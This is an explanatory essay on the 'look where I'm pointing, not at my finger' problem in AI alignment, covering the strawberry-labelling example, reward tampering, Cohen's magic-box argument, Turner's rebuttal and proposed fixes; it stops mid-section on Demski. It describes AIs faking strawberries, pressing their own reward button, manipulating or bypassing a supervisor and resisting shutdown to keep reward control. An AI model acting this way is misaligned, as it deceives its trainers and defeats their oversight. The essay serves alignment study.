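# "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger": how an AI trained on labels can learn to pursue the label

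## The strawberry example and the problem it states

"Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" is the name of a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what their makers intend. One common way to teach an AI a goal is to have a person label examples of it. The AI may then learn to pursue whatever produces the label instead of the thing the person was labeling. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), published on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the problem through an example about a strawberry. The name echoes a Buddhist saying about people who stare at the finger pointing to the moon. Dan Lusthaus (2013), in *Nagararjuna finger pointing to moon reference?*, finds the saying in a commentary that Kumārajīva translated into Chinese in the first decade of the fifth century.

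The AI in the example is a "Task AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can reason across most fields as people do. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a Task AGI as one that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of AI a Genie and contrasts it with a Sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. A Genie can ask its users what they meant, and they only need to describe one job to it, whereas a Sovereign would need something close to a full account of what is good. The Arbital entry says this still only reduces the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

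The AI in the example is told to get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of its webcam. A person could buy one at the supermarket, but the AI first has to learn what counts as a strawberry and which object is the pedestal. Yudkowsky divides the teaching between two people to keep their causal roles separate. User1 chooses strawberries and other objects and places them in view of the webcam, some on the pedestal and some off it. User2, the labeller, watches the scene and presses a button whenever she sees something that looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. Each press labels the case as an instance of the goal. From many such cases, the AI should work out the goal concept, a rule for telling which states of the world meet the goal.

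After training, the AI produces its own objects to put in the room, perhaps with User2 still at her button giving feedback. This makes two failures possible that could not happen while User1 was choosing the objects. The AI could make a plastic strawberry so realistic that User2 presses the button, or it could build a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it. In both cases, there is no real strawberry on the pedestal. But if the AI checks whether the event counted as a positive instance, it finds only that the button was pressed, so it has no indication that it failed.

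Suppose we add a supervisor, User3, who watches all this and has an override button for fake strawberries. This does not change what the AI is after. Yudkowsky suggests in a parenthesis that the AI could model User3 as well, and then manipulate or bypass him. User3's verdict, like User2's, depends on what a person sees and judges, and reaches the AI through a button. An AI that has learned to get the button pressed can learn to get it pressed without an override, either with a better fake or with a second robot. Arbital's *Environmental goals* makes the same argument about a second signal meant to report tampering with the first, since a capable enough agent will eventually be able to tamper with the second signal too. The argument is about very capable systems. User3 would catch a clumsy fake, and that might be enough against a weak AI.

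Yudkowsky presents labelled cases as only one possible way to tell an AI to fetch a real strawberry. Arbital's *Task identification problem* adds a reason why designers might have to use them instead of giving the instruction in words. If the AI's algorithm is fixed, they may have to state the task in whatever form the algorithm accepts, which may be labelled training cases.

### From the farm to the button

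Yudkowsky's general statement of the problem rests on where a label comes from. Each press of the button is the last event in a chain of causes, which in the strawberry case runs roughly like this:

farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → it sits on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it to be a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The referent, the thing the trainers mean, is the strawberry on the pedestal. The finger is User2's judgement and her hand on the button, which are the trainers' only means of pointing at the referent. Events nearer the farm are upstream of the referent, and events nearer the button are downstream.

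During training, the events in the causal chain occur together or not at all. When a strawberry is on the pedestal, it came from a farm, it looks like a strawberry to User2, and she presses the button. When a tennis ball is on the pedestal, none of this happens. The labels therefore fit several goal concepts about equally well. Yudkowsky lists three rivals to the intended one: objects that come from strawberry farms, objects that cause User2 to think that something is a strawberry, and any chain of events that ends with the button being pressed. The first shows that an AI can also learn a goal that lies earlier in the causal chain than the strawberry. An AI with that goal would presumably reject a strawberry from somebody's garden, which is a minor problem. The other two lead to plastic fruit and running robots, and Yudkowsky also argues that a sufficiently knowledgeable AI will find that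 they fit the labels better than the strawberry does.

### The picture and the label

The AI might also conclude that the pixels from its webcam are the goal, a mistake that is easy to confuse with the previous one. It learns from those pixels and never from the strawberry itself. Yudkowsky (2016) discusses this error separately in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. The trainers want to convey that a nearby cause of the image is a strawberry. An AI that instead learns that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry might carry out its instructions by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam.

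The same point appears in the middle of the strawberry page, in a paragraph that uses a glove as the example instead. The AI sets up a realistic monitor in front of its webcam and displays an image of a glove on it. The paragraph begins with an editing note, "move this to sensory identification section", but was never moved. The glove is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the one-line summary of the problem on Arbital's task identification page still mentions a glove and a "glove-labeling button".

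The strawberry sends light in two directions, one might say, to the webcam and to User2's eyes. An AI that mistakes the image for the goal has gone wrong on the first path, and an AI that mistakes User2's response for the goal has gone wrong on the second. Setting the possible tricks side by side shows that they come apart:

| What the AI does | Webcam shows a strawberry | Button goes down | Strawberry on the pedestal |
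|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches a real strawberry | yes | yes | yes |
| Puts a screen in front of the webcam | yes | no | no |
| Makes a convincing plastic strawberry | yes | yes | no |
| Sends a robot to the button | no | yes | no |

The second row assumes that User2 looks at the room with her own eyes. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a shorter version of the example that puts her in a control room. If she could see only the feed from the AI's webcam there, the screen would fool her too.

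An AI can avoid the first error and still make the second. Suppose it has learned to care about the causes of what it receives rather than the pictures themselves, as its trainers hoped. User2's belief that she is looking at a strawberry is one of those causes, and so is the pressure on the button. Both are facts about the world outside the AI, so it could pursue either of them instead of what its trainers intended.

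The image error has occurred in a laboratory. In the comments on Arbital's list of open subproblems, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano passes on a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group demonstrated a task to a robot, which Christiano thinks was putting a block into a slot. They trained the robot to recognise success and then to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it looked to the cameras as though it was in the slot, when it was actually far away. Christiano believes the group fixed this by adding information about the position of the robot's joints. He tells the story from memory and grants that it does not show the full difficulty. Adding a sensor works as long as the robot has no way to make that sensor misreport too.

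In all these cases, the trainers want what Arbital calls an environmental goal, which is a goal about the state of the world rather than about what the AI's sensors or reward channel report. Arbital's example is an apricot on a plate. A human observer again presses a button. User2's press was evidence about what the goal is, but this press is a reward, a signal that the AI's training drives it to obtain. Arbital lists four ways the AI can get the reward without a real apricot on the plate. It can make fake apricots or gain control of the physical button, as in the two strawberry failures. It can also change the relation between the button and the signal it receives, or take over the channel that carries the signal. These last two add links to the chain after the press, between the button and the AI.

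Wireheading is obtaining reward by acting on whatever delivers it, instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a later post from the same research programme, says that agents that predict and maximise their reward have an incentive to hack whatever system feeds them rewards, and calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". Yudkowsky does not use the word on the strawberry page, though the robot at the button is wireheading. The plastic strawberry is a less clear case, because the button and the wiring are intact and User2 is doing her job as she understands it, but she cannot tell a strawberry from a fake.

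### One small goal

The strawberry problem is part of a broader problem that Yudkowsky (2015), in *Value identification problem*, defines as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from outcomes without value. The broader problem includes some very hard ones, such as the complexity of human values, but the strawberry problem leaves out nearly all of these. In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky (2016) limits the aim to conveying a local goal such as "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". He treats as separate problems whether the AI mugs somebody to get the strawberry, what side effects it causes, and any philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean. He supposes that people have a good enough idea of what a strawberry is, so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them.

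That last condition matters because User2's sense of what a strawberry is works well when objects turn up on pedestals for ordinary reasons, but is much less reliable against an AI that is searching for objects she will accept. The narrowing therefore helps the argument, because if trainers cannot safely convey even a goal that no one disputes, disagreement about values is not the obstacle.

Yudkowsky wrote these pages within a few months of one another. He began the list of open subproblems on 15 March 2016 and updated it on 14 April. The page about sensory data is dated 14 April, and the page on goal concepts 15 April. Both already refer readers to "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", which he last edited on 9 September 2016 and never finished. Besides the stray glove, that page has the words "strawberry diagram" in two places where a drawing should be. Ryan Carey, a reader of the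 list of subproblems, reported that its diagrams were missing too.

Arbital's makers had hoped it would succeed Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017, according to the announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Yudkowsky had written roughly a quarter of a million words for it. In early 2025, the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky did his research, to move Arbital's public articles, including the strawberry page, to the forum's wiki.

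### Can one state the problem yet?

Under the page on goal concepts, Christiano questioned whether problems of this kind were ready for discussion. He thought it would be hard even to separate them from one another, or to tell which were real, until somebody specified more precisely what goals and concepts are. He wrote that one needs at least a rough model of a powerful AI in which the questions make sense, "just to keep things vaguely on track".

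Yudkowsky replied that the questions had obvious formulations for an unbounded agent, an idealised AI with unlimited computing power. A concept is whatever classifies states of the world, sharply or fuzzily, as positive or negative instances. For an agent that tries to do well enough and then stops, a goal concept picks out the set of worlds the agent is trying to bring about. The more general version is a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. Christiano asked how communicating a goal concept differed from communicating a goal. Yudkowsky answered that communicating a goal means communicating the concept to an agent that will then optimise for it.

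These definitions are clear enough to make sense of the strawberry example, but they assume an AI with a separable goal, a part of its design that could specify "strawberry on the pedestal" or, by mistake, "button pressed". Yudkowsky conceded that a separable goal is "more ephemeral" in a neural network trained by reinforcement, so Christiano's complaint still partly applies to such networks. We can still ask whether such a network would pass up the plastic strawberry, but the answer would describe its behaviour in a new situation and need not correspond to any one concept inside it.

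Christiano raised a further disagreement in his comments on Yudkowsky's list of subproblems, using burritos as his example. One approach is to hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as its trainers intended. Another is to define a burrito as whatever would be accepted as one, given enough time, by some identifying process that people can actually run. He felt "hopeless" about the first approach and preferred the second, which amounts to improving the label until an AI can safely pursue it. A plastic strawberry that passed every check in such a process would count as a strawberry, so the approach depends on how good the process is. Christiano was optimistic that people could build a good enough one, though he expected that they would have to solve a number of big research problems first.

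## Why labelled examples can favour the wrong goal

Christiano's plan to improve the label matters for the next step of Yudkowsky's argument, which relies on the labeller's mistakes. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and her finger hits the button while the AI is looking at a scarf, so the scarf is labelled a positive case. Facts about strawberries or strawberry farms don't explain this label, and neither does User2's psychology, since she never mistook the scarf for a fruit. To predict the labels as accurately as possible, the AI has to learn that positive cases are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

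A concept further down the causal chain can always predict the labels at least as well as one further up, and it does better whenever something goes wrong between the strawberry and the button. A strawberry's shape is one of the things that make User2 press the button, so an AI that can predict her presses has to know what strawberries look like. If it knew only about strawberries, it could not allow for mistakes caused by her eyesight or footing. Yudkowsky concludes that, for an AI that understands enough of the world, the best model of the labels will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

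### Counting the mistakes

An example with invented numbers shows how large the advantage can be. User2 labels 1,000 cases. A plastic strawberry fools her into pressing the button in ten of them, and her finger slips in two more.

| Goal concept | Labels it gets wrong | Bits behind the best concept |
|---|---|---|
| "strawberry" | 12 | 80 |
| "what User2 takes for a strawberry" | 2 | 13 |
| "whatever presses the button" | 0 | 0 |

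We calculated the last column by treating each concept as a rule that may be wrong 1% of the time. A label that fits the rule has a probability of 0.99, and one that breaks it has a probability of 0.01. Each miss makes the labels 99 times less likely under that concept, which is about 6.6 bits (one bit is a factor of two). Twelve misses come to about 80 bits. An AI that began by thinking the concepts equally likely would now favour "button" over "strawberry" by almost a trillion trillion to one.

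Many learning methods start out favouring simple rules, and a standard way to do this is to halve a rule's starting probability for every extra bit in its description. "Strawberry" is presumably the simpler concept, since "whatever presses the button" has to cover User2, her eyesight and the state of the floor. But this preference is enough to favour "strawberry" only if "button" takes over 80 bits more to describe, which is ten characters of plain text. An AI that knew nothing about people would need far more than that to describe User2, but one that already had a detailed model of people and buttons might need less, because it would only have to refer to part of that model.

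More data of the same quality widens the gap. With 10,000 labels and the same error rates, it grows to about 800 bits, while User2 takes no longer to describe. Cleaner data narrows the gap, and if the trainers found the ten plastic strawberries and threw those cases out, "strawberry" would trail by only 13 bits. With no errors, all three concepts would fit the labels equally well, and the choice between them would depend only on the preference for simple concepts.

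Preventing the slips would do much less, since the plastic strawberries account for 66 of the 80 bits. The plastic strawberries are also easier for an AI to learn from, because good plastic fruit tends to fool User2 and will do so again. The AI can predict a slip only if it observes something like the banana peel, and otherwise has to treat the slip as noise.

### Experiments that favour the button

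An AI that was unsure which concept its trainers meant might experiment to find out. It could put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal, and if User2 pressed the button, the prediction based on "strawberry" would be wrong. It could also paint a real strawberry blue, and if she didn't press the button, that prediction would be wrong too. To test whether the label depends on User2's judgement or on the button, the AI could press the button itself while the pedestal was empty, and the case would be labelled positive.

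The label is only a record of the button, so whenever it differs from the referent, it still matches the button. All of these experiments are valid tests of what produces the label, but the AI can't learn from them what the trainers wanted, because it has interfered with the channel that was supposed to carry that information.

The fault may also stay hidden for a long time. Yudkowsky suggests that it could be a "context disaster", Arbital's name for an AI design that behaves well during development and badly once the AI is more capable or its situation has changed. Suppose that during development the AI has only a crude idea of people, so that describing User2 would take several thousand bits. The labels then strongly favour "strawberry", and the AI treats the twelve bad labels as noise and fetches real strawberries in every test. Once it learns enough psychology to describe User2 in fewer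 than 80 bits, the same labels favour a different concept.

This story assumes that the AI keeps revising its goal concept after development. If its designers froze the concept at the end of training, the AI could learn all about User2 and still fetch strawberries. But the designers then couldn't correct an honest mistake about strawberries by showing the AI more examples.

### From labels to rewards

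The problem of the robot that runs to the button is an older one in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations before they reach it. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises their argument, a reward-maximising agent uses the box because doing so gives it the top reward of 1 at every step, while it expects less than 1 on average without it. Agents built to reach a goal or to make correct predictions also use the box, but agents built to seek knowledge do not do so consistently. The same paper notes that these arguments are formal in style but not complete proofs.

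*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains how an agent could come to treat its input as the thing to maximise, using an argument that closely resembles the strawberry one. Michael Cohen explained it in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the example, a magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

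The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. On what Cohen calls the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number that the camera sees. These two numbers have always been the same, and the magic box never makes a mistake, so the past rewards fit both hypotheses equally well. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which fits only the proximal hypothesis.

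Cohen took the word "distal" from a philosophical puzzle, the problem of distal content. He says that earlier arguments about AI risk had missed that both hypotheses are viable. But Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point six years before, so Cohen probably reached it independently.

Six assumptions lead from the magic box to a conclusion about advanced agents in general:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
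2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

If the first four hold, the agent runs the experiment and adopts the proximal hypothesis. It then has a reason to take control of the camera and to stop people from switching it off when they notice. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers add that more energy can always reduce the risk of damage to the camera, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

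The assumption about bias corresponds to the 80 bits in the strawberry example. Cohen says it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that evaluates chess games. The program would never test the second hypothesis. But an agent that does useful work in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

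One of the podcast's hosts asked whether trainers could teach the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times and telling it that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, perhaps a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which is slightly longer than before, while the distal hypothesis stays the same. Many such additions might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent ever to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this can work.

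Wireheading and learning the wrong concept are separate faults, even though either can lead an AI to send a robot to press the button. An AI that has learned "what User2 takes for a strawberry" has the wrong concept, but it makes plastic fruit and has no reason to touch the button. An agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward may know what a strawberry is and still seize the reward channel. If its designers end the rewards after training and have the AI judge its plans by the concept it has learned, there is no reward left to seize. But if that concept is "button pressed", the AI will still send the robot to press it.

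### Does training create a desire for reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that agents trained with rewards will come to pursue reward. He proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward strengthens the computations that led to it during training. In his example, a person rewards an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The AI is processing information about trash at those moments, so training strengthens its habits of recognising trash and picking it up. Later it learns what the button does. If it has come to value clearing up trash, it would leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons and less trash would end up in the can.

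Turner argues that training selects for everything that accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If the goal is always the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness itself.

Turner's argument is a serious objection to the example of the robot at the button but a weaker one to the example of the plastic strawberry, because it does not guarantee that the AI will learn the intended goal. If User2 rewards real and plastic strawberries alike, training strengthens whatever the AI computes in both cases, which may be only "red, pointed, with seeds". An AI can acquire that goal without wanting reward or modelling User2.

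A reader in the forum discussion asked Turner what would happen if the reward matched the goal only 99.5% of the time but always matched the button. (In the strawberry example, the labels match the goal 98.8% of the time.) Turner thought this would change little, and that training might just be slower even if half of the agent's successes went unrewarded. But he thought an agent that happened to hit the button early in training, while still exploring, would come to value the button or something correlated with it.

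The reader then proposed an experiment on a grid. The agent does a simple task near its starting point, and some distance away an automated system sets a row of buttons whose pattern determines the reward. The pattern matches success at the task 99% of the time. The reader expected an agent trained by plain gradient descent to learn the task and never touch the buttons, provided random meddling with them usually greatly reduced its reward. The reader also expected many agents that plan with a model of their world to learn to set the buttons, and an agent designed to explore to do so even more reliably. Turner said these sounded somewhat like predictions he would make. So the two largely agreed that the outcome depends on the learning algorithm and on what the agent tries early on.

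In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it plan with a model of the world. People disagree about how much that leaves out. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum in 2024, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

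Turner has called the paper by Cohen and colleagues a very strong version of the view he opposes, and the hosts of Hear This Idea put his objection to Cohen. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To work out what counts as success in each game, the agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and selects only on lives that organisms have actually lived, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can test behaviour in imagined situations too.

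To Cohen, saying that a chess program "just wants to win" is the same as saying that it believes reward comes from winning. Either way, the program must have a very strong bias towards the intended goal. The disagreement is then about how often ordinary training produces such a bias. Turner expects the agent to acquire some goal tied to the task before it understands its reward, while Cohen expects capable agents to remain uncertain about what produces reward and to run tests to find out.

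In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) applies the worry to agents that plan. He is responding to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mainly from their own experience, with user feedback shaping the reward. In the designs he considers, a learned "value function" scores each plan, and training pushes its scores towards the reward. He grants that the scores can still differ from the reward, just as many people avoid an addictive drug although taking it would be rewarding. This is close to Turner's point about the trash-collecting AI.

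Byrnes does not find this reassuring. Where the value function follows the reward, the agent has a motive to exploit the way its designers measure success. An agent rewarded for the steps a user's fitness tracker records can strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's approval can force the user to approve. Where the value function departs from the reward, nobody knows what the agent will pursue, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. He makes a partial exception for the language models of 2025, which got most of their behaviour by imitating human writing. His essay refers to another of Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital pages, so it belongs to the same line of thought as the strawberry argument.

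Language models also weaken one of Turner's arguments. He argued that an agent forms its values before it learns about reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped the argument and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

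*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when training will favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and with enough variety such reasoning can dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. Turner had allowed for something like this in 2022, when he noted that training strengthens a habit suited to one task only on that task, but can strengthen thinking about reward on all of them. Another toy model, in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, supports his emphasis on early exploration by showing that what a system ends up learning can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first. Both results come from simplified mathematics, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports from experiments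 on language models that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training proceeds.

### What the argument needs

The better fit of "button" matters only if the AI chooses its goal at least partly by how well each candidate predicts the labels. A planner that weighs explicit hypotheses does this. A network trained by policy gradients does it only loosely, and Turner's account of strengthened habits may describe the outcome better in that case. The labels must also contain errors that the AI can explain, or the AI must be free to run experiments that separate the label from the referent. Without either, the candidates predict the labels equally well and the AI adopts the simplest one.

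For the fault to appear, the AI must understand its labeller well enough to describe her simply, and it must have that understanding while its goal can still change. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI gains this understanding late, so the fault also appears late. A language model has it before anyone rewards the model, so a developer might find the fault early through testing, unless the model can also tell that it is being tested.

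To seize the button, an AI also needs a way to reach it, and it has to expect that people won't undo what it has done. An agent that considers only the next few rewards would gain little from an elaborate plan to secure them. For the plastic strawberry, an AI only needs to have learned, from ten bad labels in a thousand, what User2 will accept. It doesn't need access to the button or a long-term plan.

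## Ways to direct the AI at the object itself

Removing the ten plastic strawberries would help, but trainers can only remove the fakes they notice. Yudkowsky looks instead for methods that would lead the AI to the real strawberry even when another concept fits the labels better.

### Staying close to the examples

Conservatism means making the AI meet its goal in ways that closely resemble the examples its trainers showed it. If User1 bought every strawberry at one supermarket, a conservative AI would buy the same brand at the same supermarket. It would not send a robot to the button, since none of the positive examples came about that way.

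Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with a number puzzle. Somebody has a rule in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules agree with these answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

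A learner that prefers simple rules picks the first, "odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and 9 to the power of 999, though neither looks much like the examples. The last rule accepts only the four examples, so an AI that followed it could never produce a new number. A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that accepts as few cases as possible. One reader suggested penalising false positives a hundred times more than false negatives, but this wouldn't rule out "odd numbers", because that rule makes no mistakes on the training data.

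Conservatism is attractive because trainers don't have to think of every bad case in advance. In Arbital's example, an AI sees five burritos and five other objects, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't rule out poison. If the trainers add a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin as a negative example, the AI may still use ricin, and if they add ricin, it may still use radioactive iodine. But the five burritos it saw were all harmless, so a rule drawn tightly around them could exclude all three poisons without anyone listing them. The rule has to apply to the burritos themselves and not to pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

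The AI can also be conservative about its plans. To make a burrito, for example, it can cook with ingredients from a shop instead of inventing tiny machines that assemble one. If the best plan includes an unusual step, the AI could flag that step for a person to check.

This leaves the AI with fewer ways to do its task. If the supermarket has sold out, it may give up even though there are strawberries in the garden next door. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An AI that has studied scans of 10,000 screwdrivers might refuse to make another because it can't copy any of them exactly. It may notice, for example, that its paint is a slightly different shade and be unable to mix the right one. They were not sure there is a natural middle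 ground between rules that are too simple and rules that are too narrow.

Conservatism also depends on good positive examples. In the invented set of 1,000 labels, ten of the positive cases were plastic strawberries, so making another plastic strawberry would count as conservative. A powerful AI that searches everything its rule accepts for the best option may also find a dangerous one. Arbital suggests counting an option as unusual if it is the only acceptable one with some special property the AI was looking for. But any plan is special in at least one way, since the AI chose it.

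### Asking which goal was meant

In ambiguity identification, the AI notices that its examples fit several goals and asks which one its trainers meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses a machine learning fable about a neural network that seemed to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The photos with tanks were all taken on sunny days and the rest on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A person might have spotted both patterns and asked about them.

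An AI can ask many questions without asking that one. Suppose it has learned to identify tanks by brightness, and it shows its user random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user says that none of them is a tank. The AI concludes that only very bright pictures show tanks, so it has a more exact boundary for the wrong concept.

KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh published in 2008, comes closer to what the trainers need. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, a KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible given the labels so far. It classifies a new case only if all the hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs "don't know", a person supplies the label, and the learner drops the hypotheses that the label rules out. The hypotheses "tank" and "bright" would disagree about a photo of a tank on a cloudy day, so a person would label it. Under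 the right conditions, the learner needs only a limited number of these labels and makes no critical errors.

Those conditions are strict. Researchers had efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as a short list or linear rules with few variables. One of the hypotheses must also be correct, meaning that its probabilities match the labels. "Strawberry, with a 1% chance of a random slip" fails this test because User2's button presses for good plastic fruit aren't random. A variant of KWIK can handle some cases where no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

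In the strawberry example, the learner's questions can also make matters worse. If it asks about a plastic strawberry by putting one on the pedestal, User2's press leads it to reject the hypothesis its trainers intended.

Yudkowsky therefore thinks the AI may have to ask in words, or describe an imaginary case from enough angles for a person to understand it. A plastic strawberry on a pedestal might fool User2, but if the AI asks her whether a plastic strawberry that fools her would count, she can say no. This works only if the AI describes the case fully and honestly, and getting an AI to report what it knows is a separate hard problem, called eliciting latent knowledge. A capable AI could also influence User2's reply.

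A reader of Arbital's page on ambiguity thought a moderately sophisticated AI could work out for itself what a person would say about each proposed concept. On this view, the hard part is making the AI want to ask, since it can already tell what to ask about. Another commenter replied that an AI can't assume it knows what a "user" is, or what a user wants, while it is still learning these things. The same disagreement came up again later with language models.

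### Keeping the labeller out of the concept

Yudkowsky's third proposal is aimed specifically at the pointing problem. The AI would first build a causal model of the room, with separate parts for the fruit, User2 and the button. It would then learn a simple, direct relation between a strawberry on the pedestal and a press of the button. The algorithm would not let this relation pass through the model of User2 or the force on the button, because these are either too complicated or too far downstream.

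With the 1,000 labels from earlier, the AI would have to explain every press by what was on the pedestal, even though it would get twelve labels wrong. But if it keeps looking for a better fit, it may find one that obeys this rule. It could learn that positive cases have a certain gloss, shade of red and spacing of the seeds. These are all properties of the object, but a complicated enough list of them would describe exactly which objects User2 can't tell from strawberries, so the AI would have rebuilt its model of User2 inside its concept of a strawberry.

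Arbital calls the general pattern the "nearest unblocked" problem. When designers forbid an AI's preferred solution, the AI tends to find the most similar one that they didn't forbid. Here the forbidden relation could go unseen during training and return once the AI is able to learn those complicated properties.

Yudkowsky still thought that machine learning researchers might solve this, and he gave four reasons. An algorithm might recognise when its description of the fruit starts to include ideas that belong in the description of User2. Strong penalties might push everything the AI learns about User2 into her own part of the model. Designers might wait until the AI knows strawberries well and then stop the concept from becoming more complicated. Or the causal model might be so coarse that the people monitoring it would notice if a person's psychology were hidden in its description of the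 fruit.

The limit on complexity is the easiest of these to picture, but designers have to impose it at the right moment. If they do it too early, the AI can't learn about unusual strawberries, and if they do it too late, the concept may already include User2's mistakes. The other three suggestions assume that the AI's model has a part that represents User2 and that an algorithm or a person can find it, but a neural network may not be organised that way.

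### Measuring the distance to a known good state

Taylor and colleagues discuss nearly the same problem under the name "generalizable environmental goals". In their example, an AI has to put a sandwich in a room. It has a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button when there is food. An object with the right weight and appearance could fool the camera, the scale and the person. Since a highly capable AI might fool better sensors too, the researchers tried to define the goal in terms of the AI's own model of the world.

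First, a person puts a real sandwich in the room while the AI watches, and the state that the AI believes the world is in becomes the goal state G. A function φ then summarises each possible state S as a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state depends on how far its summary is from that of the goal state:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The highest possible utility is zero, for a state whose summary is identical to that of G. Everything depends on what φ keeps and what it leaves out. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing a φ that helps to predict what the AI would observe in the future, given the actions it might take. They test this on three states:

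- In state A, the AI has put a sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has held a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock on the scale and tricked the person into pressing the button.
- In state C, it has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a simulated world that contains a sandwich.

States A and B produce the same readings at first. But if the AI moved the camera, it would see a sandwich in state A and a sheet of paper in state B, so φ has to tell the two apart. A plastic strawberry should likewise fail, because it looks different from a real one when cut open and never rots. The method relies on human judgement only when the trainers set up the goal state, so User2's later mistakes don't affect the goal.

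This version fails in state C. The simulated world there is Ring and Orseau's "delusion box". If the simulation is good enough, everything the AI could observe from then on matches what it would observe in state A, even if it moves the camera. A φ chosen to predict future observations doesn't need to distinguish the two states, so both get almost the highest utility.

The proposed fix takes the past into account. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so the summary of that moment should be far from the summary of state A. If φ can change only slightly from one moment to the next, the summary of state C must also be far from that of state A. For example, if the earlier moment is 10 units from A and φ can move by at most 1 unit per step, then C is at least 9 units from A. If A matches the goal state exactly, the utility of C is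 therefore at most −81.

But that limit applies to each step separately, so the summary could have drifted all the way to A after nine more steps inside the box. Taylor and colleagues offered the repair as an idea worth exploring and had not worked it out formally. They also saw no obvious reason for an AI to program a whole virtual world when it could make a sandwich, but thought it was more likely to program one if the real task was very difficult.

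### Judging hypotheses instead of examples

Abram Demski took up this part of the agenda in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, which cites the agenda but not the strawberry page. Demski compares three ways to teach an AI to build bridges.

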